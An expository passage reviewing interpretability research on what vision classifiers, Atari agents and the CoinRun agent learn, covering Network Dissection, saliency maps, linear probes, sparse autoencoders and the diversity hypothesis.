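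The training task also made a large difference. The researchers trained versions of AlexNet on various tasks, and the one that learned to classify scenes had detectors for the most concepts, more than the one trained on ImageNet. They suggest that this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting those objects helps to identify it. Versions trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the pieces of an image back in order, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input had no colour. A different network, trained to write captions, had many object detectors.

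Zhou and colleagues also continued training an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 still detected the same concept afterwards. Among the others, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. When a unit's concept changed, the new one often shared a colour, texture or shape with the old one.

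The number of detectors also depended on the network's design, independently of the data and task. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, slightly improved accuracy but produced significantly fewer detectors. The researchers suspect that it makes the units easier to rotate during training. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced detectors for many more concepts at similar accuracy, but widening it further added few. Another network could therefore have few nameable units because of its design.

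### The same features in other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four classifiers with quite different designs. They also found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on images of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not compared the networks systematically.

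Network Dissection adds a little support. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random weights, and each trained network had a similar number of detectors, although they may not have detected the same features. Later designs also had detectors, with ResNet's covering the most concepts, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects the number of units in the layer, and VGG came first when measured as a share of units.

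In an 80,000 Hours interview published in 2021, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah was more confident that different networks form the same features, connected by the same weights. He cited CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. Its early layers resemble those of other vision networks, but its last layers contain units unlike any his team had seen. One responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". The evidence for shared features is therefore much better for early layers than for late ones, which depend more on the task.

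### Texture and unreliable visualizations

A classifier can have features for shape and still rely mostly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 31% for GoogLeNet, the network with the curve detectors.

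This preference came largely from the data. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. The new network classified images by shape 81% of the time. Later research found that networks trained on larger datasets classify images more like people do. But in a standard ImageNet classifier of that period, a unit labelled "elephant" may well respond to wrinkled grey skin rather than to an elephant's shape.

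Feature visualizations can be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to a classifier that could distinguish photographs from the synthetic images used in feature visualization. The altered units behaved normally on photographs, but their visualizations showed whatever the researchers had chosen. Ordinary classifiers have no such circuit, so this shows only that the method can be fooled. However, the researchers also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processes visualizations very differently from photographs in most of its layers. A visualization that clearly shows a dog's head is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the unit detects dogs' heads, unless tests on real photographs confirm it.

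### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether modern networks are easier to understand than older ones. They might be, because they have more units, and so less need to put several features in one, and because their decisions are closer to human ones. The study used over 1,900 online participants and 767 randomly selected units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet to one with 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million.

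Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. In the easiest version, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks scored better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. With feature visualizations as examples, scores were lower for every network. An average of 80% could mean that 60% of units were obvious and participants guessed on the rest, or that all units were moderately clear. The average alone doesn't show which, but Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between units in the same network.

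The researchers then tested people on a harder version of the task for two of the networks, using photographs with less extreme activations. Even a small step, to the 99th percentile, sharply reduced the scores, which fell close to chance when the examples were visualizations. Units that were clear in the easy version were not necessarily clear in the harder one. People could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly without being able to predict its response to more ordinary images.

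These results are consistent with the work on curves. Participants had 18 images and a few seconds or minutes to understand a random unit, while Cammarata and colleagues had months to study ten units of their choice. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how easily people understand a unit from examples, but a unit can track something real even if examples don't make it easy to understand. Their study covered only single units, so it would also have missed any feature that corresponds to a direction across several units.

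### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Many units in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualizations of this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, with no feature common to all three. Such units make the network's weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

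At least some of this mixing happens after the network has separated the features. One layer has a unit for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it works because cars and dogs rarely appear together. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models of superposition two years later.

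Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to search for the separate features. Gorton (2024) trained them on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many dictionary entries as each layer has units. The autoencoders found additional curve features at orientations the ten curve detectors had not covered. They also split some polysemantic units into simpler parts.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest entries to five later layers, each divided into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov found that related features tend to gather in the same branch, and that this seems to hold from one layer to the next. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed that the 5 × 5 branch of the first of these layers seemed to specialise in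 three-dimensional shapes. These studies suggest that counts of nameable units underestimate how many meaningful features a classifier has. But the results of Heap and colleagues are a reason to compare the entries with those from an untrained network before drawing that conclusion.

### How far the claim extends

ImageNet classifiers learn many features that people can name, at every depth, alongside many units that people cannot. The evidence is strongest for edges and curves in the early layers, where researchers have used the weights to work out how the units detect them. Researchers have found many more examples of parts and objects in later layers, but usually with less evidence for each. Depth alone does not reliably predict how clear a unit will be. Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between depth and clarity in seven of their nine networks, but later layers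 were clearer in the two trained with captions. For most units, the name describes only the strongest responses, not a latent variable that the unit tracks over the whole range of inputs.

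## What Atari agents learn

When a researcher looks for a nameable feature in an Atari agent and finds nothing, either the network lacks the feature or the method missed it. In the second case, another method may find the feature in the same network. But if the feature is missing, a linear probe should usually fail too, because a direction that tracks a variable makes that variable decodable. Researchers have reported results of both kinds.

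### Seven algorithms, one network design

Such and colleagues assembled agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three training runs for each game and algorithm. All the agents' convolutional layers have the same design. A2C and IMPALA improve a policy by gradient descent, as PPO does. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn action values. Rainbow adds several later improvements to DQN, and Ape-X learns from hundreds of copies of the game running at once. The other two algorithms are evolutionary.

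The first layer's weights connect directly to the screen, so a researcher can display them as small pictures. In agents trained by gradient descent, some of these pictures look like edge detectors. The pictures look more random when an agent failed to learn, as DQN and A2C often did in the game Venture. The evolutionary agents' weights are irregular even in games where they scored about as well as the others.

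Crisp edge detectors seem to be missing from this layer. A faulty method is an unlikely explanation, because reading these weights requires no search. Such and colleagues suggest that the edge detectors are less crisp than those in vision networks because Atari screens are visually simpler than photographs. That cannot explain why the evolutionary agents, which played the same games, have even less regular weights.

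Other first-layer filters are easy to interpret. The researchers recorded which patches of the screen activated each filter most. In a Rainbow agent trained on Seaquest, one filter was always most active at the same place on the screen, perhaps giving later layers a fixed reference point. Another responded to blinking objects, such as the oxygen meter when it runs low. The agent's input contains four successive frames, so a single layer can detect blinking. An ImageNet classifier, which receives one photograph at a time, could not have this feature.

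The submarine detector is a unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent. The researchers noticed it in a video of the network's activity, where the brightest unit followed the submarine around the screen. The patches that activated it most strongly also showed submarines. Both methods suggest that the unit detects submarines, but neither shows what activates it more weakly or whether the agent uses it.

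Activity in the evolutionary agents looked more spread out, and the researchers found no such unit. This may be partly because of how the agents played. A Seaquest player has to shoot fish and return to the surface for air. In every run, the evolutionary agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of oxygen, while the agents that learned action values used more sophisticated strategies. An agent that stays at the bottom has less need to track the submarine's height. A2C agents behaved the same way as the evolutionary agents, so comparing their units with those of Ape-X agents could help separate the effect of behaviour from that of evolution.

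### Rainbow against DQN

Such and colleagues also applied feature visualization to output units. For a Rainbow agent in Seaquest, the result contained shapes resembling a submarine and the seabed. For a DQN agent, they saw nothing recognisable, whether they maximised or minimised the outputs.

This comparison rests on one game, one training run of each algorithm and one published image from each. The outputs also mean different things. A DQN output estimates the return from an action, while Rainbow assigns probabilities to many possible returns, and the output in its image is the probability of a very low one. The Rainbow image therefore came from a search for a situation likely to go badly, and the DQN image from a search for one with a high or low estimated return, so the images might differ even if the earlier layers had learned the same things.

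Results from those layers suggest that they may have. The researchers visualised the first four units in each agent's third convolutional layer. In Seaquest, both agents' units appeared to respond to kinds of objects, combinations of objects and blinking. In Pong, the visualisations for both agents showed vertical lines resembling paddles and small shapes resembling balls. The only other difference in Rainbow's favour was in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The researchers visualised three units from each agent's fully connected layer, and one of Rainbow's seemed to respond to the lanes.

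The researchers could not interpret the visualization of one unit in a Rainbow agent trained on Seaquest, but the patches of real screens that activated it most showed the submarine close to the surface. Anyone relying on visualization alone might have concluded that the unit had no meaning.

### A generator that produces recognisable screens

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had a similar problem on a larger scale. They trained a version of DQN for two million steps on each game and searched for images that strongly activated it. They used the usual methods to keep the images natural, including blurring, penalties on abrupt changes between pixels, and random shifts, rotations and crops, but the results still looked nothing like the game. Hilton and colleagues later had the same problem beyond the first layer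 of their CoinRun agent.

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that the agent's features are "not complex enough" to produce meaningful images. But they also say that a search starting from noise is too unconstrained, so the method may be the problem instead. An Atari agent trains on screens from a single game, and nothing in training controls its response to other images. The search could therefore find strange images that activate the network more than any real screen does, even if the network has a good feature for the submarine.

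Their solution was to restrict the search to images that resemble the game. They recorded 10,000 frames of the agent's play and trained a second network to compress each frame $s$ into a code of 100 numbers and rebuild it. The training penalty has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s)$$

The first, $\mathcal{L}_p$, is the squared error between the original and rebuilt pixels, with more weight on pixels that strongly affect the agent's output. The second, $\mathcal{L}_a$, is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the two frames. The last keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn code gives a plausible screen. The constants $\eta$ and $\lambda$ balance the parts. To find a screen for which the agent estimates a high return, the researchers adjust the code instead of the pixels.

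The generator was tested by having agents play from its rebuilt frames. In Pong, an agent that averaged 14 points on real frames fell to −8 with an ordinary compression network, which tends to lose the ball because the ball covers so few pixels. With the full penalty, the score returned to 14. In Q\*bert, the penalty raised the score only from 26 to 31, compared with 64 on real frames, so the rebuilt frames still lacked something the agent needed.

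The images are recognisable largely because of the generator. They looked almost equally clear for an agent trained with a different algorithm, and the method produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy. A clear image is therefore not evidence that the agent has a nameable feature.

The content of the images can still be informative. When the researchers looked for Seaquest screens that made each action seem most valuable to the agent, many of the screens for every action showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible move then, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to resurface. They watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation. This shows a flaw in the policy, but the agent might still have a feature for low oxygen that it failed to connect with going up.

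### Reading variables from the game's memory

Probes don't require producing an image. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated code from 22 games to find where the console's memory stores variables such as positions, scores and lives. This gave them the true values of 5 to 41 variables in each frame, depending on the game, and 308 across all the games.

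For each variable, they trained a linear classifier on 35,000 frames to choose among the 256 values that a byte of memory can hold, and tested it on 10,000 others. They dropped variables that hardly changed and kept duplicate frames out of the test set. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's answers of a given value that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true cases of that value that it finds:

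$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score of 1 is perfect. Near misses count as errors, so predicting position 81 when the answer is 80 scores the same as predicting 200. A network that represents the ball's position only roughly could therefore score poorly.

The main experiment compared ways of training a network without rewards. A variational autoencoder compresses and rebuilds frames. A pixel predictor, a simple world model, predicts the next frame. CPC and ST-DIM are contrastive methods, which train the network to pick out the true later frame from a set of others. ST-DIM also does this for small patches of the screen. An untrained network and one trained directly on the memory values served as reference points. The table gives F1 scores on frames from a PPO agent's play.

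| Input to the probe | Small objects | Player's position | Other objects' positions | Score, clock, lives | Other variables | Average over games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common value) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Pixel predictor | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
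| CPC | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on memory values | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

On average, the untrained network scored as well as the autoencoder, and it scored slightly higher on frames from random play (0.44 against 0.40). Anand and colleagues suggest that the convolutional design itself helps. Small objects, such as balls and missiles, were the hardest to decode for every method. In many games these objects matter most, but they cover so few pixels that a network trained to rebuild or predict whole frames can ignore them with little increase in error.

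None of these networks had learned to play. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed the features of PPO agents trained for 50 million steps, again on frames from PPO play. The average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.11 for always giving the most common value and 0.38 for the untrained network, so training by reward appears to have made these variables harder to decode. The trained agents scored lower than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, the same in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis.

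Part of the gap comes from games the agents never learned to play. The PPO agents scored zero or less in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge, the trained network's F1 was 0.07, against 0.68 for the untrained network. Excluding these four games narrows the gap, but the trained networks still average 0.29, against 0.35 for the untrained ones. The trained networks' F1 was no higher even in Pong and Boxing, which the agents played well. The Pong agent won by the maximum 21 points, but its F1 was 0.09, about the same as the untrained network's 0.10. In Boxing, F1 was 0.12 for the trained network and 0.30 for the untrained one.

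This is the most direct evidence that Atari agents lack features for many variables, but it has several weaknesses. The probes read the layer just before the outputs, where an agent may already have discarded everything except what it needs to choose an action. The submarine unit was in an earlier layer. The averages also include the game score and the clock, which an agent can usually ignore without losing points. And because the probes get no credit for near misses, a Pong agent that represents the ball's position only to within a few pixels could play perfectly and still have a probe score close to zero. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need checking with other agents.

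### Which parts of the screen matter

Some researchers have looked instead at which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that saliency maps based on gradients were hard to interpret, so they blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy changed:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

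Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'$ is the frame with one area blurred, and $\pi$ is the list of scores that the softmax turns into action probabilities. They repeated this across the screen and made a separate map for the value function.

The maps suggested strategies that were hard to see from the play alone. A Pong agent won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was preparing this shot, blurring its own paddle changed the policy, but blurring the ball hardly did. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the opponent and the ball move predictably, so the agent could rely on a memorised sequence of moves. However, they blurred only the current frame, and this agent has a memory, so it may have been tracking the ball from earlier frames. The map therefore does not show that the agent lacked a feature for the ball.

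In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, some partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors they had cleared, and the ghosts and even the player's own character had little effect on them. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero rather than a penalty. This could explain why the agents had not learned to track ghosts, but the researchers did not test it by changing the reward.

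They did test the method on agents that relied on a known cue. They added a few pixels to the screen showing which move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. For a control group, these pixels were random. The two groups looked alike when they played, but the maps clearly showed that only the first relied on the added pixels. In a separate test, 31 students watched one agent from each group play Breakout. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they also saw the maps.

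A saliency map can therefore show where a useful cue is, but researchers often go further and make claims about what the agent represents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they found, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional or more direct evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and no obvious experiment could disprove this.

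To test such explanations, Atrey and colleagues used rebuilt versions of two games in which they could change the game state. A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map for their A2C agent did highlight a tunnel. If the agent had a general feature for tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways, but the highlight's strength changed with the tunnel's position. This is only weak evidence against a general tunnel feature, because they measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

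The other game was Amidar, in which the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. Since changing only those digits affected play, the map correctly marked the score as important, but it could not show how the agent used the score or how badly a change would hurt the agent's play.

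Atrey and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies. Enemies close to the player appeared brighter on the saliency map, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot test them. A saliency map is therefore poor evidence that an agent has an "enemy feature" or that it lacks one.

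### Sparse autoencoders on Q-networks

If an agent's features correspond to directions rather than units, a sparse autoencoder might find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, a student project, DuPlessie applied one to a DQN trained on Ms. Pac-Man. The agent has fewer than 880,000 weights and plays only moderately well. Its last hidden layer has 512 units. The autoencoder has 2,048 entries and keeps the 50 largest for each frame.

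DuPlessie examined several entries by hand. One was active in about 1% of frames, consistently when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. Only one set of weights separates this layer from the outputs, so he could calculate exactly how the entry affects each action's value. It raises the values of continuing left or turning up and lowers the value of turning back, which makes sense because the player has already eaten the dots behind it. The entry is easy to interpret, but it may combine separate features for position and direction, as in the earlier "red circle" example.

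Such entries are a small part of the dictionary. About 80% of the dictionary's entries never became active in 1,000 test games, which leaves roughly 410. Since 50 are active at a time, each of the 410 is active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers entries that are active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many of the 410 are active less often than the average, but he examined too few to estimate what share of them a person could name. Running the same procedure on an untrained DQN would show how many nameable entries come from the game's images alone.

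*Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) extended the work to 24 agents. The autoencoders again produced fewer interpretable entries, and more inactive ones, than DuPlessie expected from research on language models. The best agents' autoencoders had about 400 to 550 active entries. Agents whose autoencoders had more tended to play worse, though the fitted relationship explained only about a third of the variation.

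He offers three possible explanations. Playing Ms. Pac-Man well may require only about 400 features, so the agent would have no use for others. The network may be strongly biased towards giving each feature its own unit, which would limit the number to around 512. Or the autoencoders may have failed to generalise, in which case the count doesn't measure how many features the agent has.

An agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, provides a precedent for the second explanation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that every interpretable autoencoder entry it identified already existed in a single channel. Entries for the agent's actions scored on average 5.9% lower on F1 than the channels. Comparing the autoencoder entries with the 512 individual units in the Ms. Pac-Man agents would show whether the same is true there.

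## The diversity hypothesis and the CoinRun experiment

An Atari agent trains on a single game that starts in much the same way every time, so it can score well by memorising what to do at each point in a familiar sequence. CoinRun can give an agent a new level in every game, so this kind of memorising doesn't work. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this variety was why they could name features in their CoinRun agent. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction "if and only if" its training data are varied enough at that level. A level of abstraction is a scale at which things can vary, such as patterns of pixels, objects or the rules of the game.

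The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims. One is that variety is necessary ("only if"):

1. A person can name a feature only if it is general, meaning that it responds to the same thing in many different situations.
2. Training produces general features only if they work better than memorised details.
3. When the training data vary too little, memorised details work just as well.
4. Therefore, when the training data vary too little, the network will have few features that a person can name.

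The other claim is that variety is enough ("if"):

1. When the training data vary widely, memorised details fail and only general features work.
2. A person can usually name a general feature.
3. Therefore, widely varying data usually produce features that a person can name.

Hilton and colleagues admit that the second claim is not strictly true, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. If every level had a different background that never affected the reward, training would not favour a feature for the background. They still expect the claim to hold very often in practice, because when a network fails to generalise, the usual cause is a lack of variety.

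Both arguments have a doubtful step. Features can be general even if nobody can name them. Ilyas and colleagues found invisible patterns in photographs, and a classifier trained on those patterns also works on new photographs. Memorised details may also be harder to learn than general features, even when both give the same score. A network might learn a single coin detector sooner than it memorises a hundred levels, in which case nameable features could form without much variety in the training levels.

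### How the researchers found features

Hilton and colleagues focused on the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They used a method called integrated gradients to divide the value function's estimate among that layer's activations and find out which ones mattered.

Let $a$ be the layer's activations for one screen and $F(a)$ the value that the remaining layers compute from them. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path on which all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values:

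$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a coin with brightness $x = 2$ and output $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ is blank on an ordinary saliency map. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by 2 gives 1, which is the coin's whole effect on the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. A coin usually has a positive attribution because it raises the estimate, and a saw usually has a negative one.

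The result is 32 numbers for every position on every screen. To reduce them to a few features, the researchers sampled a few thousand screens and put the attributions in a table $X$, with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

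$$X \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction, or mixture of channels, and $U$ gives the amount of each direction at each position. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

Finally, they looked at the patches of real screens where each direction was strongest. They found directions for saws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right, among others. These names are approximate. The coin feature also responds to the small square in the top left corner that turns white when the character runs right at full speed. Later layers can probably tell the two apart by position, because a coin never appears in the left half of the screen. Another feature, labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", often responds to platforms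 without a saw, although its strongest examples all contain a saw.

The features also helped explain some of the agent's errors. In one game, the value function's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

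### Making the agent blind to saws

To test whether the agent uses these features, Hilton and colleagues removed them one at a time. If $v$ is the direction for saws, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves everything else unchanged. ($I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) The researchers built this step into the weights of the next layer and had each edited agent play 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

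| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made failures from saws about 34 times as common, without increasing failures from enemies. The researchers did not report the effect of removing a random direction, but general damage to the network would probably have increased other failures too. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also increased failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The agent therefore relies on both features to avoid the obstacles they are named after.

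In the last row, the saws are invisible, so the agent has no visual information about them. This raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, compared with about 12 for removing the feature. By this measure, the edit made the agent only about 39% blind to saws. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure to find and remove more directions, but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

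The agent must therefore have other ways to detect saws. Its network has no connections that skip a layer, so all the information about saws has to pass through the edited layer. The remaining information must lie in other directions of that layer, including some that the method did not label as saw features. An inspector who monitored only the saw feature would miss much of what the agent uses to avoid saws.

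### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the diversity hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained new agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. For example, an object in the background should have no effect.

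The completion rates in the table are averages over the two agents. The last two columns give each researcher's ratings of the first and second agent.

| Levels in training set | Completed, training levels | Completed, unseen levels | Features rated interpretable (mean) | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% | 53%, 15% | 9%, 4% |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67.3% | 13% | 23%, 14% | 9%, 6% |
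| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74.2% | 14% | 11%, 15% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90.1% | 35% | 45%, 24% | 26%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97.5% | 68% | 90%, 54% | 56%, 73% |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 98.8% | 85% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% |
| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99.3% | 84% | 91%, 96% | 70%, 78% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, despite the differences inside their networks. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value function's estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. If an agent is sure to reach the coin in $n$ steps, the value is $0.999^n$. It can estimate this by recognising where it is in a familiar level, without detecting the coin or any saws. This agent's features focused on irrelevant objects in the background, which could help it recognise where it was.

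The two researchers often disagreed. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 9%. Across all 14 agents, their ratings differed by an average of 17 percentage points. Even so, the lowest rating for any agent trained on 10,000 levels or more (53.75%) was just above the highest for any agent trained on 3,000 or fewer (52.5%). The overall trend is larger than the disagreement, but the ratings are too noisy to show exactly where the increase begins.

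Hilton and colleagues acknowledge other flaws. The raters could sometimes guess which agents had trained on few levels, because those agents had smoother value functions. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. Hilton and colleagues describe the results as "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

Another difficulty is that the method selects features by their effect on the value function. In an agent trained on 100 levels, it could miss a saw detector that affects only the choice of actions, or one that the agent hardly uses. A linear probe for the positions of saws would help to settle this. If the probe did equally well on agents trained on 100 and 100,000 levels, and better than on an untrained network, the agent trained on 100 levels would have information about saws that the ratings had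 missed.

### Why only one layer was interpretable

Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to name features in the other four convolutional layers. They think this is because CoinRun randomises only the arrangement of objects, and the agent detects objects in the third layer. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features in the early layers seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours that detect them. The game also has few rules, and they never change. Features in the later layers seemed to respond to mixtures of objects that the researchers could not decipher.

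This match between the layer and what the game varies led the researchers to add "at a given level of abstraction" to the hypothesis. It also fits the results for image classifiers, which have nameable features at every depth and are trained on photographs that vary in texture, shape and content. But the researchers noticed the match before they formed the hypothesis, so it is not an independent test. They varied the number of levels but did not separately vary the visual patterns or the rules. Training agents on games with many different rules would be a better test. If the hypothesis is correct, these agents should have nameable features in their later layers.

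The network's design also affected the result. The researchers reduced an existing design from 12 convolutional layers to five so that the agent would be easier to interpret. They report that this change seemed to make the most difference, because it concentrated the object features in one layer. In the larger network, these features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones. Someone examining a single layer of that network might have concluded that the agent had few nameable features, even though the game was just as varied.

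The methods may favour objects too. A patch of a real screen can show a coin or a saw, but it's much harder for a patch to show that the character is about to land on an enemy. If a later layer had a feature for such an event, the patches that activated it most strongly might look like an arbitrary mixture of objects.

### The failure of feature visualization

The researchers could name features in the third layer using real screens, but feature visualization produced only shapeless clouds of colour for that layer. They tried changing how far the image shifted between steps. They also penalised extreme colours, which made the brightly coloured area smaller but no clearer. Finally, they searched for images that activated a mixture of channels instead of one, and for images whose activations resembled those of a real screen. None of these changes noticeably helped.

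The researchers then tried to make the game itself more visually varied. They retrained the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated drawings for the characters and objects. They also added noise to the screen, both independently for each pixel and in larger patches. Finally, they briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to mislead it. None of these changes improved the visualizations.

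Hilton and colleagues say the likely explanation is that playing CoinRun takes little visual ability. Even with random drawings or noise, an agent can probably identify an object from a small arrangement of pixels. This shortcut works on the game's own screens, but the network responds unpredictably to other images the search can reach. The attributions fit this explanation, since on one screen the ten most important combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total.

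These failures led the researchers to suggest two refinements to their hypothesis. The first is that a lack of variety at one level of abstraction may affect features at other levels, whereas the original version treated each level separately. The lack of variety in pixel patterns seems to have made the object features harder to visualise too, perhaps because the search has to work backwards through the early layers to reach the image. The second refinement is that variety may matter only in relation to what the task requires. Random drawings make the screen more varied, but if the old kind of shortcut still works, training does not favour better visual features.

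The second refinement makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If more variety fails to produce human-interpretable features, a defender can always reply that the task didn't require the network to deal with that variety. To rule out that reply, a researcher would have to determine beforehand which shortcuts the added variety removes, for example by checking whether a small patch of pixels is still enough to identify a saw.

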